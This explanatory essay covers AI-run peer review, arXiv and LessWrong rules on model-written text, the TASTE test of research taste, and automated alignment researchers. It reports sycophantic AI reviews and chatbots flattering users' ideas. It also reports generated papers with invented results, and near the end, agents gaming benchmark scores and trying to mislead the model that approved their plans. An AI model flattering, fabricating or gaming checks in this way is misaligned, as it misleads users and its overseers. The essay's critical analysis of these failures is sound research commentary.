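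The human experts seem to have scored the papers much lower than the models did. Gemini's scores differed from the experts' by 2.73 on average, and the highest score it could give was 6. If it nearly always scored a paper higher than the expert did, the experts' average was at most about 3.3, although papers needed 4.0 from the models to reach the experts. This is an inference from the published figures, because Bianchi and colleagues don't give the experts' average.

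GPT-5's scores came closest to the experts' scores, but that isn't strong evidence that it could tell good papers from bad. If most of the experts' scores were 2, 3 or 4, a program that gave every paper a 3 would also have been within a point of them on average.

### Praise and criticism

Bianchi and colleagues found sycophancy in the reviews, mostly in Gemini's. Gemini called one paper, on generating human-like text, "technically flawless, rigorously evaluated, and highly impactful". The human expert found that the paper did not present its literature study in detail or fully analyze its three datasets, and suspected either that the authors had not finished the experiments or that "only the positive results were cherry-picked". The two reviews therefore disagreed about whether the paper's evidence could be trusted.

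One effusive review doesn't prove sycophancy in the strict sense, because Gemini might have been generous to every paper, whatever its authors claimed for it. Distinguishing sycophancy from general generosity would require a test like the one by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, which varied how confidently each paper was worded.

The AI reviewers also made useful criticisms. All three noticed that one paper's abstract contradicted its contents, including on which gene best predicted the course of a disease. In another paper, a reviewer caught a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. These examples don't show how often the reviewers were right, because the organizers chose them.

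*Jr. AI Scientist* describes a system that tries to improve on an existing paper. Its developers submitted three of the system's papers, and all three were rejected. The reviewers complained of small improvements, limited novelty, missing comparisons with other methods and thin theory. The developers agreed with all four complaints.

The same team found a more worrying problem with DeepReviewer, a smaller model trained specifically to review papers. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* says that one of the researchers picked the best of several generated papers by reading them alongside the code and results. For one topic, DeepReviewer gave the chosen paper a 6 and others 6.25 and 6.50, but the team found more invented numbers and unsupported claims in the higher-scoring papers. This was only a handful of papers, but it is easy to believe that fabrication raised the scores, since an invented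 result can be as strong as the author likes and DeepReviewer was given only the paper.

Checking the code would catch some of these cases. Agents4Science had an AI agent audit the submitted code, and its *Paper Submissions* page has a column for the results, but Bianchi and colleagues did not analyze them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* describes a manuscript that reported 1,000 random repetitions of a test. An AI reviewer read the Python code and found that it ran 68 fixed ones.

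### Flagged references

The organizers also searched the web for every reference and flagged those without a match. Only 111 of the 253 papers, about 44%, had no flagged reference. Bianchi and colleagues treat this as an estimate of the share of papers without fabricated references, a stronger conclusion than the method supports.

Such searches also miss real works, often because the software misreads the PDF, and small error rates add up when one flag is enough to count against a paper. Suppose a paper has 30 genuine references and the checker wrongly flags 2% of them at random. The chance of at least one flag is

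1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%.

The true error rate is unknown, and Bianchi and colleagues don't report checking the flags by hand. The other 56% of papers therefore can't be compared with GPTZero's 1% for NeurIPS, which is based on references that a person confirmed as faulty.

Fabrication was still a problem at the conference, and some authors reported it themselves. In the section on their AI's limitations, one wrote that "a high proportion of references were hallucinated or only loosely related". The loosely related references are citation padding, which a title search would not detect.

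### Human involvement and acceptance

Authors had to state how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analyzing the data, and writing. AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions, but in 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better work tended to involve more human input.

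About seven of the accepted papers were fully AI-driven, compared with the eleven expected from their share of submissions. The conference accepted roughly 12% of the fully AI-driven papers and 21% of the rest. With so few papers, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur a little under one time in five even if autonomy had no connection with acceptance.

Even a larger gap would not show that autonomy made the papers worse. People who let an AI system do everything may also have spent less time choosing a question, used a weaker system, or submitted whatever came out to see what would happen. Authors estimated the percentages themselves and may have defined human contribution differently. If the reviewers saw these declarations, that could have affected the scores directly, as Leysen and colleagues found with later models.

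The pattern also disappears under a looser definition, where AI did more than half the work at every stage. That describes 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers. A proper test would give teams the same research questions, randomly assign which teams get human help, and hide from the reviewers which papers had it.

### Newer models and later conferences

All three reviewers were 2025 models, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. There appears to have been no second Agents4Science. The conference's site, *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025*, lists only the first.

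The Indian university BITS Pilani and the research group Lossfunk planned a similar event, CAISc, for July 2026. Its *Call For Papers* describes one track for problems whose solutions a program can verify, such as finding the densest way to pack shapes, and another for open-ended questions, where AI reviewers would assess the papers. Human experts would make the final evaluation in both tracks. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published results to compare with the 2025 figures.

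In a separate test, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had a model reviewer assess papers by AI agents and by people, then sorted its verbal recommendations by hand into acceptances and rejections. The reviewer would have accepted 41.0% of the papers by Claude Code, 12.8% of those by OpenAI's Codex, 5.1% of those by Kimi Code, and 52.0% of the human papers that ICLR 2025 had rejected. The reviewer evidently did not favor AI-written papers across the board, though it was very lenient toward the rejected human papers.

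It also accepted 21.6% of the papers by FARS, a fully automated system. *FARS* (2026) reports 282 human reviews of 140 of the system's papers, and only one review gave the top mark for soundness.

By September 2026 the ranking could be reversed. Torres (2026), in *No. 027*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, describes ScientistTwo, a Google system whose papers scored higher than accepted human papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, but notes that the scores came from AI reviewers. The papers may well be good, but such scores are hard to interpret if a system has learned what AI reviewers rate highly. *Jr. AI Scientist*, for example, revises its drafts in response to comments from AI reviewers.

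Newer models have not removed the differences between strict and generous reviewers either, as Hamroun found with four models in 2026.

### Mirror, an automated journal

Agents4Science had human experts and organizers at the end of the process. *Mirror*, an interpretability journal published by a group called the Machine Institute, is fully automated. Interpretability is the study of how models work internally, and safety researchers hope to use it to find out, for instance, whether a model is hiding its intentions. A false result could therefore lead a developer to trust a monitor that doesn't work.

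The Living Library's *Mirror* entry reproduces the journal's statement of aims. The journal argues that AI is already speeding up capabilities research, and that interpretability research will fall behind unless AI speeds it up too. It welcomes small and confirmatory findings because AI systems can read far more papers than people can. It expects its papers to become training data for future systems that do safety research.

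The statement does not explain how *Mirror* accepts papers or name an editor or reviewer who checks them. The journal may have internal checks that the statement leaves out. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent reproduction of any of its results. When the founders of the Alignment Journal came across *Mirror*, they asked their readers whether anyone found it useful.

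Interpretability research needs outside checks. Barez and Abdullah (2026) argue that the field has no standard way to audit experiments. They describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behavior in a model. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much to compare the two papers.

Automated research adds failures of its own. To show that a component inside a model causes a behavior, a researcher has to change the component and see whether the behavior changes. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk by researchers who built an AI agent to evaluate such work, describes studies that claimed to have done this kind of test but had used checks that couldn't establish a cause. The researchers also said they did not know how to evaluate the agent.

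An invented example shows how much repeating studies could help a journal that publishes in bulk. Suppose AI systems test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. If they detect 80% of the true ones and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones, they will report 80 real findings and 45 false ones, so 36% of their findings will be wrong. If a second team repeats all 125 studies with the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, it will confirm about 64 real findings and two false ones, and the share of wrong findings will fall to about 3%. But if the second team uses the same model and the same flawed test, it may confirm nearly all of the 45 false findings.

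Someone also has to take responsibility for publishing the result. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) accepts that AI reviews can replace human ones for improving a paper, but argues that the decision to publish still needs an accountable editor with human reviewers the editor trusts. Readers knew who had made that decision at Agents4Science, but *Mirror*'s statement of aims doesn't name anyone they could ask about it.

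## Limits on submissions to arXiv and LessWrong

Authors post most AI safety work on arXiv or LessWrong before peer review, and other researchers may cite it months before a conference decides whether to accept it. Only a moderator checks it before it appears. On arXiv, volunteer moderators with expertise in the subject decide whether a paper belongs on the site and meets basic scholarly standards. Both sites have tightened their rules since 2025 because language models have made papers and posts much quicker to write.

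### arXiv's rules in 2025 and 2026

The first restriction came on 31 October 2025 and covered position papers and survey papers, which review a body of literature. According to arXiv's notice, *Attention Authors* (2025), a journal or conference must peer-review and accept such a paper before the author submits it to the computer science section. Authors must supply proof of acceptance, and The Decoder reported that arXiv will probably reject papers without it. arXiv had been receiving hundreds of surveys a month. It presented the change as stricter enforcement of existing practice, not a new policy.

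According to Gault (2026) of 404 Media, arXiv began requiring new authors to have an endorsement from an established author in January 2026. Previously, an academic email address had been enough.

In May, arXiv added a penalty for careless use of models. According to a statement quoted by 404 Media, authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. This evidence includes fabricated references and remarks that a model left in the text, such as a note to replace the numbers in a table with real ones. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before they can post them on arXiv. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, had described the threshold in the same terms.

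According to the statement, nobody can trust anything in the paper after such a lapse. That goes much further than the NeurIPS board did, but the ban doesn't depend on this claim, because a fabricated reference shows a failure to check even if the experiments are sound.

The ban's weak point is enforcement. Research integrity experts welcomed it but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). GPTZero found fabricated references in 1% of NeurIPS papers. At that rate, arXiv would receive about 400 such papers a month, and a person would have to confirm every case. Zhao and colleagues estimate that most nonexistent references got past the moderators before the penalty existed. There seems to be no published count of the authors arXiv has banned.

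### The monthly cap

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers per calendar month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

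Moderators could already limit unusually prolific submitters, but each used their own discretion. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told 404 Media that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. This could delay other people's papers by days or weeks. arXiv complained of papers written by models, thin papers, and researchers splitting one study into several.

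The limit of two submissions a month applies to a person's total across all subjects and includes rejected submissions, according to a summary by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026). A separate limit of three active submissions at a time has existed since 2024. Papers that a co-author submits don't count toward a person's two, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the cap by taking turns submitting. This would also work for a safety team at a company but not for an independent researcher working alone, though few people can write more than two good papers a month by themselves.

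Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, the cap's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, which also had 22 weekdays. Submissions had grown by an average of just under 3% a month over the previous two years. At that rate, October would have had about 41,500, slightly fewer than the actual figure.

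One month of data still can't show whether the cap works. Conference deadlines and university terms shift papers from one month to the next, and could easily produce a difference of 600. The cap also affects only people who would otherwise have submitted more than two papers. If 500 submitters had each been sending five a month, limiting them to two would remove 1,500 papers, or 3.7% of September's total, and about six weeks of ordinary growth would replace them.

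The total number of submissions is also a poor measure of whether moderators' time is shared more fairly, which was arXiv's goal. Better measures would be how long an ordinary paper waits, how many submissions moderators reject, and how much of their work comes from the most prolific submitters. If co-authors have just started taking turns submitting, those figures will improve little.

### Testing the rule on surveys

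When arXiv restricted surveys and position papers, it gave no figures showing that models were writing more of them than of other papers. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, looked for such evidence in papers posted between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to separate surveys and position papers (together called "surveys" below) from ordinary research papers, based on titles and abstracts. The first stage of arXiv's own screening also uses only the title and abstract, according to a contact there, and a human moderator then decides on the papers it flags.

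Elazar and Antoniak estimated how many papers in each group were model-written with two methods, Liang and colleagues' word frequencies and Pangram's detector. The word-frequency method turned out to be biased. For computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, almost all of them older than ChatGPT, it estimated that models had written 13.1% of surveys and 1.9% of other papers. The true figures must have been close to zero. A standard correction for this kind of error is

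(*a* − *F*) / (*D* − *F*),

where *a* is the raw estimate, *F* the false positive rate and *D* the share of model-written papers that the method catches. If it catches all of them (*D* = 1), a raw estimate of 31.7% for surveys falls to 21.4%. The correction is large, and it assumes that the bias has stayed the same since 2022.

After correction, the estimates for 2023 to 2025 were 21.4% for surveys and 14.0% for other computer science papers. Pangram, which flagged none of the older papers, gave 20.0% and 11.4%. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is good evidence that arXiv was right about the rate.

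Both rates rose quickly. Pangram classed 43.3% of surveys and 23.3% of other papers from 2025 as model-written, although the first figure probably rests on only about a hundred surveys. These percentages are based on titles and abstracts, which authors sometimes have a model write even when they wrote the paper themselves. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged only 57.9% of them. Based on full text, the 2025 figures were 26% for surveys and 16% for other papers.

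But ordinary papers far outnumber surveys. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that arXiv posted about 141,000 ordinary papers and 12,000 surveys in computer science in 2025. They count 26,801 of the ordinary papers and 4,783 of the surveys as model-written, a ratio of 5.6 to 1. They also report percentages that don't quite match these counts, but multiplying the totals by any of the 2025 percentages gives a ratio between six and eight, so most of the model-written papers are still ordinary papers.

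They argue that the rule is therefore a poor way to save moderators' time, and that a ban on ordinary papers would save more. The comparison is unfair, since such a ban would remove over 90% of the section. By their numbers, removing every survey would eliminate about 15% of the model-written papers and 8% of all papers. That is better than removing papers at random, but it would leave most of the model-written papers and remove about 7,200 surveys written by people.

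The study also can't show how much work surveys had caused. Elazar and Antoniak asked for data on rejected papers but did not get it, so they could study only what arXiv posted. If moderators were already rejecting most of the surveys they received, they had much more work than 12,000 papers would create. Moderators can also check for proof of acceptance quickly, while an expert needs some time to judge whether a survey is good.

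### What governance research could lose

The restriction affects some parts of computer science far more than others. The table gives Elazar and Antoniak's estimates for several of arXiv's categories.

| Category | Surveys and position papers | Model-written papers |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and Society | 49.2% | 20.2% |
| Software Engineering | 23.4% | 10.6% |
| Artificial Intelligence | 15.8% | 13.0% |
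| Cryptography and Security | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| Computation and Language | 9.4% | 8.8% |
| Machine Learning | 5.7% | 9.9% |
| Computer Vision | 2.4% | 7.0% |

An alignment paper that reports experiments usually belongs under machine learning, artificial intelligence or language, where the rule affects fairly few papers. Research on AI governance often appears under Computers and Society. A typical governance paper might compare proposals for licensing AI developers, or argue that companies should have to report accidents. It draws on laws, policy documents and earlier research, and may contain no experiments. Elazar and Antoniak point out that papers in such fields often combine an argument, a literature review and some data, so a moderator has to decide whether such a paper counts as a position paper.

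The Computers and Society category would lose half its papers only if none of its surveys and position papers had passed peer review. Some had, but the study did not count them. Others will appear on arXiv later, once a journal or conference accepts them. For governance work, a delay can do as much damage as a rejection, because an analysis of a bill is of little use after the vote.

Some authors may not find a venue for their surveys. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025), which supports stricter treatment of surveys, says that people post them on arXiv partly because few formal venues welcome them. It proposes creating a formal venue for them with strong peer review. Without such venues, many authors have no realistic way to get the acceptance that arXiv requires.

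SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences and the obvious alternative, stopped taking most papers on AI topics at almost the same time, for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), explained that the pause gave moderators some relief and time to write a policy. Moderators still accepted some empirical research on AI in society, case by case. That winter, authors could still publish unreviewed arguments about AI policy on an organization's website or a forum, often with less outside scrutiny than a preprint server provides.

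### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025), the site's first rules on text from language models, barred such text from a person's first submission. Established users could include it if they vouched for everything in the post, spent at least one minute on every 50 words, and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later admitted that the style condition amounted to a ban, which they had enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else.

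LessWrong had replaced its earlier rules by mid-March 2026. Under *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, a post may contain model output if the author puts it in a block labeled with the model's name. The rule covers text that a model wrote, even if a person later revised it, and text that a person wrote but a model substantially revised. Text that a model only lightly edited is exempt, as are computer code and text in the author's own words about facts or arguments that a model helped to find.

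The moderators' reason is that a post should serve as testimony of what the author believes. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, the author should be able to answer. When a model rephrases a paragraph, it can add a qualification or strengthen a verb without the author noticing.

Software checks each post for unlabeled model text and automatically rejects those that score above a threshold. The moderators lowered the threshold in 2026 and extended automatic rejection to established users. One moderator's comments suggest that the moderators use Pangram. They also rely on their own judgment, and the policy's only guidance on how much editing is "substantial" is "We'll know it when we see it." New users face a higher standard, and a first post that consists mostly of labeled model text is unlikely to be accepted.

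There seems to be no regular published total of rejections. One user searched the public list of rejected posts and found that moderators had rejected about a dozen by hand for model writing in six months, compared with 507 posts accepted in February 2026 alone. The user concluded that such rejections were rare but did not count rejections made by software, which were the great majority on the list, so the true rate could be many times higher.

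Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected to the new rule. He often dictates a full draft, has a model turn the recording into prose in his own style, and then edits the result. Read literally, the rule would have required him to label several of his widely read posts as model output, and he expected readers to skip anything with that label. He proposed letting authors declare instead that they stood by a text as fully as if they had written it themselves.

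A moderator replied that people, including some of the site's most respected users, are surprisingly bad at judging whether that is true of their own posts. But the moderators said Nanda's posts were fine, because the detector had scored them zero and the rule was not meant to stop people from cleaning up dictation. So they judged him partly by how the finished text read, although the policy is about how the author produced it. An unknown researcher who used the same method but had a less distinctive voice might have been rejected automatically.

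The exemption for research help leaves a larger gap. The moderators had featured a post about solar storms that its author had researched with a model's help. When a commenter brought it up in the discussion of the new policy, a moderator replied that people had talked themselves into believing it was full of major errors. Another reader had shown the post to an expert, who thought most of its plasma physics was wrong. The moderator then conceded that it had more errors than he would have liked, though he still thought the main argument was sound. Labeling the model's sentences would not have helped, because the problem was in the facts. Another commenter said that for this reason they would rather know which claims came from a model than which words did.

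Some users worry about the opposite problem, that the labels will drive away good automated research. One argued that somebody who spends weeks guiding an AI agent to a real result in alignment will see it grouped with careless posts. A moderator answered that models could not yet do such research, and that if they learned to, the first results would probably come from AI companies, which have no trouble finding readers. The claim about what models could do was based on the models of early 2026 and is now outdated.

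AI agents may submit posts only with a human co-author who has put real thought into the post and vouches for it. The 2025 policy, still in force on this point, makes one exception. An agent may post little-known information alone if it has good reason to believe that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects, even if someone wants it kept secret.

The Alignment Forum appears to have no separate rule on text generated by language models. Posts by outsiders usually reach it when a member or moderator promotes them from LessWrong, so they have already passed LessWrong's filter. Promotion depends on relevance and quality, and users have complained that the criteria are unclear.

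### When a chatbot praises an idea

Many people whose posts moderators reject sincerely believe they have found something. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a 2025 LessWrong post by the user eggsyntax, warns them that a growing number of people think they have made an important discovery with a model's help, and that far more of these people have fooled themselves than have found anything new.

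Someone who works alone describes a half-formed idea to a chatbot. The chatbot restates the idea in the field's technical language, often describing it as original and important. This sounds like an expert's opinion to a person with no colleagues in the field. Each later exchange builds on the assumption that the idea is sound, and after a few weeks the person may have a long document with its own terminology but no test that the idea could have failed.

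Sycophancy makes a chatbot's praise very weak evidence that an idea is right. Suppose that one such idea in a hundred is right, and that a chatbot praises 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Its praise raises the chance that an idea is right from 1% to only about 1.2%. A stricter judge that approved 80% of the right ideas and 5% of the wrong ones would raise it to about 14%. Even with that judge's approval, the author would probably be wrong, which is why eggsyntax tells people to check their idea however confident they feel.

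An author can check an idea without inviting flattery by opening a new conversation with a different model, turning off its memory of earlier chats, presenting the idea as a stranger's, and asking for the strongest reasons to think it is wrong or already known. The next step is to make a prediction that would fail if the idea were false, and test it. One reader of the post added that most of these theories contain no numbers, and that their authors rarely know the current literature well enough to see what other scientists could do with the idea.

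Alignment research is especially vulnerable to this problem because it attracts newcomers from outside universities. Many of its open questions are also conceptual, so there may be no quick experiment to show that the chatbot is wrong.

The volume of mistaken claims also hurts people whose ideas deserve attention. Another reader, who had developed a theory with a model's help, wrote to several experts after reading the post and never heard back. The reader assumed they were overwhelmed by similar-looking work. Models have become far better at research since 2025, so a model's involvement is now a weaker reason to dismiss an idea, but experts who receive many such ideas still have no fast way to find the good ones.

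### Reviewers who decline model-written papers

Some reviewers have also begun to limit which papers they review. Hullman and Siddiq (2026), in *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, invite reviewers to turn down a paper when its prose appears to be mostly AI-generated, and provide a short message for declining. They argue, much as LessWrong does, that heavily generated prose gives a reviewer less reason to assume that the authors chose their claims deliberately and can defend them. Since expert reviewers are scarce and unpaid, they may reasonably spend their time on papers where the authors' involvement is clearer.

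The main objection is that prose is a poor guide to an author's judgment. Nanda's dictated posts contain his own views, although a model wrote much of the first draft. A researcher whose native language isn't English may design an experiment carefully and have a model write it up. Pangram would probably flag many such papers, as it did reviews that a model had expanded from a person's notes. A careless author, meanwhile, can write every word by hand or have a model disguise its style.

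Hullman and Siddiq concede that AI prose is an imperfect signal of authors' involvement, and that a long-term solution should not depend on detecting it. They don't want editors to reject papers for AI prose alone, and they don't excuse reviewers who break confidentiality by uploading a manuscript to a detection service. They present the pledge as a way to push journals and conferences to get better assurance from authors before sending papers out for review.

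Until that happens, the pledge could make the review of model-written papers worse. When a reviewer declines a paper, the editor asks someone else. If the most conscientious reviewers are the ones who sign, a safety paper with generated prose and a badly flawed experiment becomes more likely to reach a reviewer who will paste it into a chatbot. The pledge also has little effect at conferences such as ICML, where many authors must review if they submit.

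Asking authors why they believe a particular claim, which is the idea behind LessWrong's policy, tests their judgment more directly. An editor could ask the authors two or three such questions before looking for reviewers. The authors would have to answer in a live conversation, since a model could write a convincing reply to an email.

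## Can models judge alignment research? The TASTE test

An editor who questions authors still has to judge whether their research is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can help with this in AI safety by asking them which of two research proposals an experienced safety researcher had preferred. The best model picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The study was part of Anthropic's Fellows Program and was meant to measure how close models are to automating safety research.

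### Building the test

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's fellows. Claude Opus 4.6 read the proposals and wrote questions that could have prompted them, such as what research would help when a defense scores well on a benchmark but fails against new attacks. The team discarded poor questions and added some of its own, ending up with 45. The same model then generated dozens of proposals for each question and helped narrow each set to three.

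Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the 135 proposals from 1 to 5. A 1 meant typical language model output, and a 5 meant something a full-time safety researcher might propose. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

Before the discussions, researchers' preferences between two proposals matched 53% of the time, about chance. After the discussions, preferences held with strong confidence matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which one researcher reported strong confidence after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. That one researcher's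 preference counts as the correct answer for the pair.

The model sees both proposals and the researchers' scoring guide, and gives the probability that each proposal is the preferred one. Baig and colleagues averaged the results over both orders, because swapping the order could shift a model's probability by up to 25 percentage points. Of the 19 models they tested, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and the lowest score was about 41%.

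The human figure is an estimate, because for many pairs no other researcher had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who set the answer, and checked which score was higher. This gave 77% agreement with the answer over 85 pairs. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

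### How much 92 pairs can show

If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent pairs correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The standard error for Fable 5's score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92), or about 5.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%. A model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's 60% is at the top of that range. Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, there would have been about an even chance that at least one would reach 60%.

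The researchers scored 17 points higher than Fable 5, with an interval of about 4 to 30 points. The data therefore support the claim that the researchers did better, but give only a rough idea of how much better. A difference between two models would have to be about 14 points to be meaningful, or somewhat less if the models tended to miss the same pairs.

Even these margins are too narrow, because the pairs are not independent. A model that badly misjudges one proposal could get all ten pairs that include it wrong and lose 11 points.

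There is better evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more room to reason, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. It also got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, well above chance.

If the 60% and the 69% come from the same runs, Fable 5 got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. In each of those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. The scoring guide said not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but models did anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points, or about three pairs.

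### What the human score means

One commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that only the researchers had discussed the proposals. Without discussion, the researchers agreed no more than chance would predict. One of the test's creators accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that they or the models had enough time and information to form a considered opinion.

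The 77% is also not the highest possible score. Suppose that each pair has a better proposal, and that every researcher independently identifies it with probability *a*. Two researchers then agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.77,

which gives *a* ≈ 0.87. A perfect judge would match the labels 87% of the time on that assumption.

Claude Opus 4.6 helped filter the proposals, which may have put models at a disadvantage, because the remaining ones probably had fewer weaknesses that a model could easily spot. Models might do better on unfiltered proposals from people.

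### The November rerun

Three months later, Sarah Wang ran newer models on the test and reported the results in a November 2026 post, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two models scored near chance and one scored below it. The result needs some explanation, since the newer models were more capable in most other respects.

Noise could explain much of it. Nearly every model had scored near chance in August, some below 50%. If three models guessed, there would be more than a 40% chance that at least one would score under 45%. Guessing becomes an unlikely explanation only if a model gets 36 or fewer of the 92 pairs (39%) right.

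Newer models may also have different preferences. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent but poor at working out what a user wants, and good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would reward. A model like that might judge proposals too literally by the question they answer, but this fault alone could lower its score only to about 40%. That is the score it would get if it got all 18 same-question pairs wrong and guessed on all the other pairs. If it got four of the 18 right, it would score about 45%. A score well below 40% would mean that the model disagreed with the researchers on the other pairs too. An editor could then do better than chance by choosing the opposite of what the model recommended.

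The labels may also reflect the tastes of ten people, all recruited through two organizations. Baig and colleagues analyzed the recorded discussions and attributed 23% of disagreements to different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, and 21% to different views of what makes a proposal valuable. On such questions a model could disagree with the label and be right, because the labels record which proposal a researcher liked, and nobody knows which project would have turned out better. This would help explain why all models score poorly, but it can't by itself explain why a newer model does worse than Fable 5, because both were scored against the same labels.

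Noise is the simplest explanation for scores close to 50%. New pairs labeled by different researchers would help test this. If the low score was noise, the new score should be closer to 50%, but if the model's preferences differ from those of safety researchers in general, the score should stay low. About 400 independent pairs would reduce the margin of error to five points.

### Other tests of research taste

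Larger tests exist for machine learning as a whole. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 proposals reconstructed from ICLR submissions and labeled with the reviewers' soundness scores. Its size means much less sampling error, but the labels still come from reviewers, who often disagree.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) gives models the literature up to 2025 and compares their proposals with what researchers published in 2026, instead of asking for preferences. Across more than 90,000 proposals, models chose the same tasks and methods as researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. A model could score badly on this measure for a good idea that nobody else pursued. However, experts who did not know which proposals were AI-written gave the lowest ratings to those that matched no human paper.

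Models look much better when the test measures results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran, and measured how much computing each model needed to match the best human expert. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert, with an interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This doesn't contradict TASTE, because choosing the next experiment after seeing the last result is a different skill from ranking two untested proposals.

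### Automated researchers with a score to improve

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave AI agents a similar advantage on safety problems. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again.

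Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve. The score on one benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would therefore score 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that achieved 90% of the possible improvement on one benchmark and 10% on another would score 30%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%. The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored.

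The agents never saw the benchmarks' test questions or any part of one further benchmark. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark. The chosen methods also did better in almost all tests with Petri, a tool in which one model stages conversations designed to provoke bad behavior and another judges the responses. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

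Twenty-eight safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, after up to eight hours of work each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and the researchers 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If chance moved scores by about three points (one standard deviation), the best-scoring of 150 equally good methods would look about eight points better than it was.

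The agents didn't need unusual taste to succeed. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one approach from the literature, in which the model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers. Giving them a researcher's idea to start from made no clear difference in 30 runs. When each attempt takes half an hour and returns a score, a poor first idea wastes little time. An earlier paper, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also found that agents beat human researchers on a problem with a measurable target, training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision.

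A score also makes the result easier for others to check. A skeptic can train the same model with the published method and run the benchmarks without judging whether the idea was clever. But someone has to choose what to measure, and models still did some of the grading. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but this check was loose enough that a drop of about 11 points could pass. All ten failures lowered scores on an instruction-following test, several by 10 points or more.

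Agents can also game a score. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, which a person looking only at the final score would have missed. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a lucky result, and in eight it tried to mislead the model that approved its plans.

### Mathematics with and without proof code

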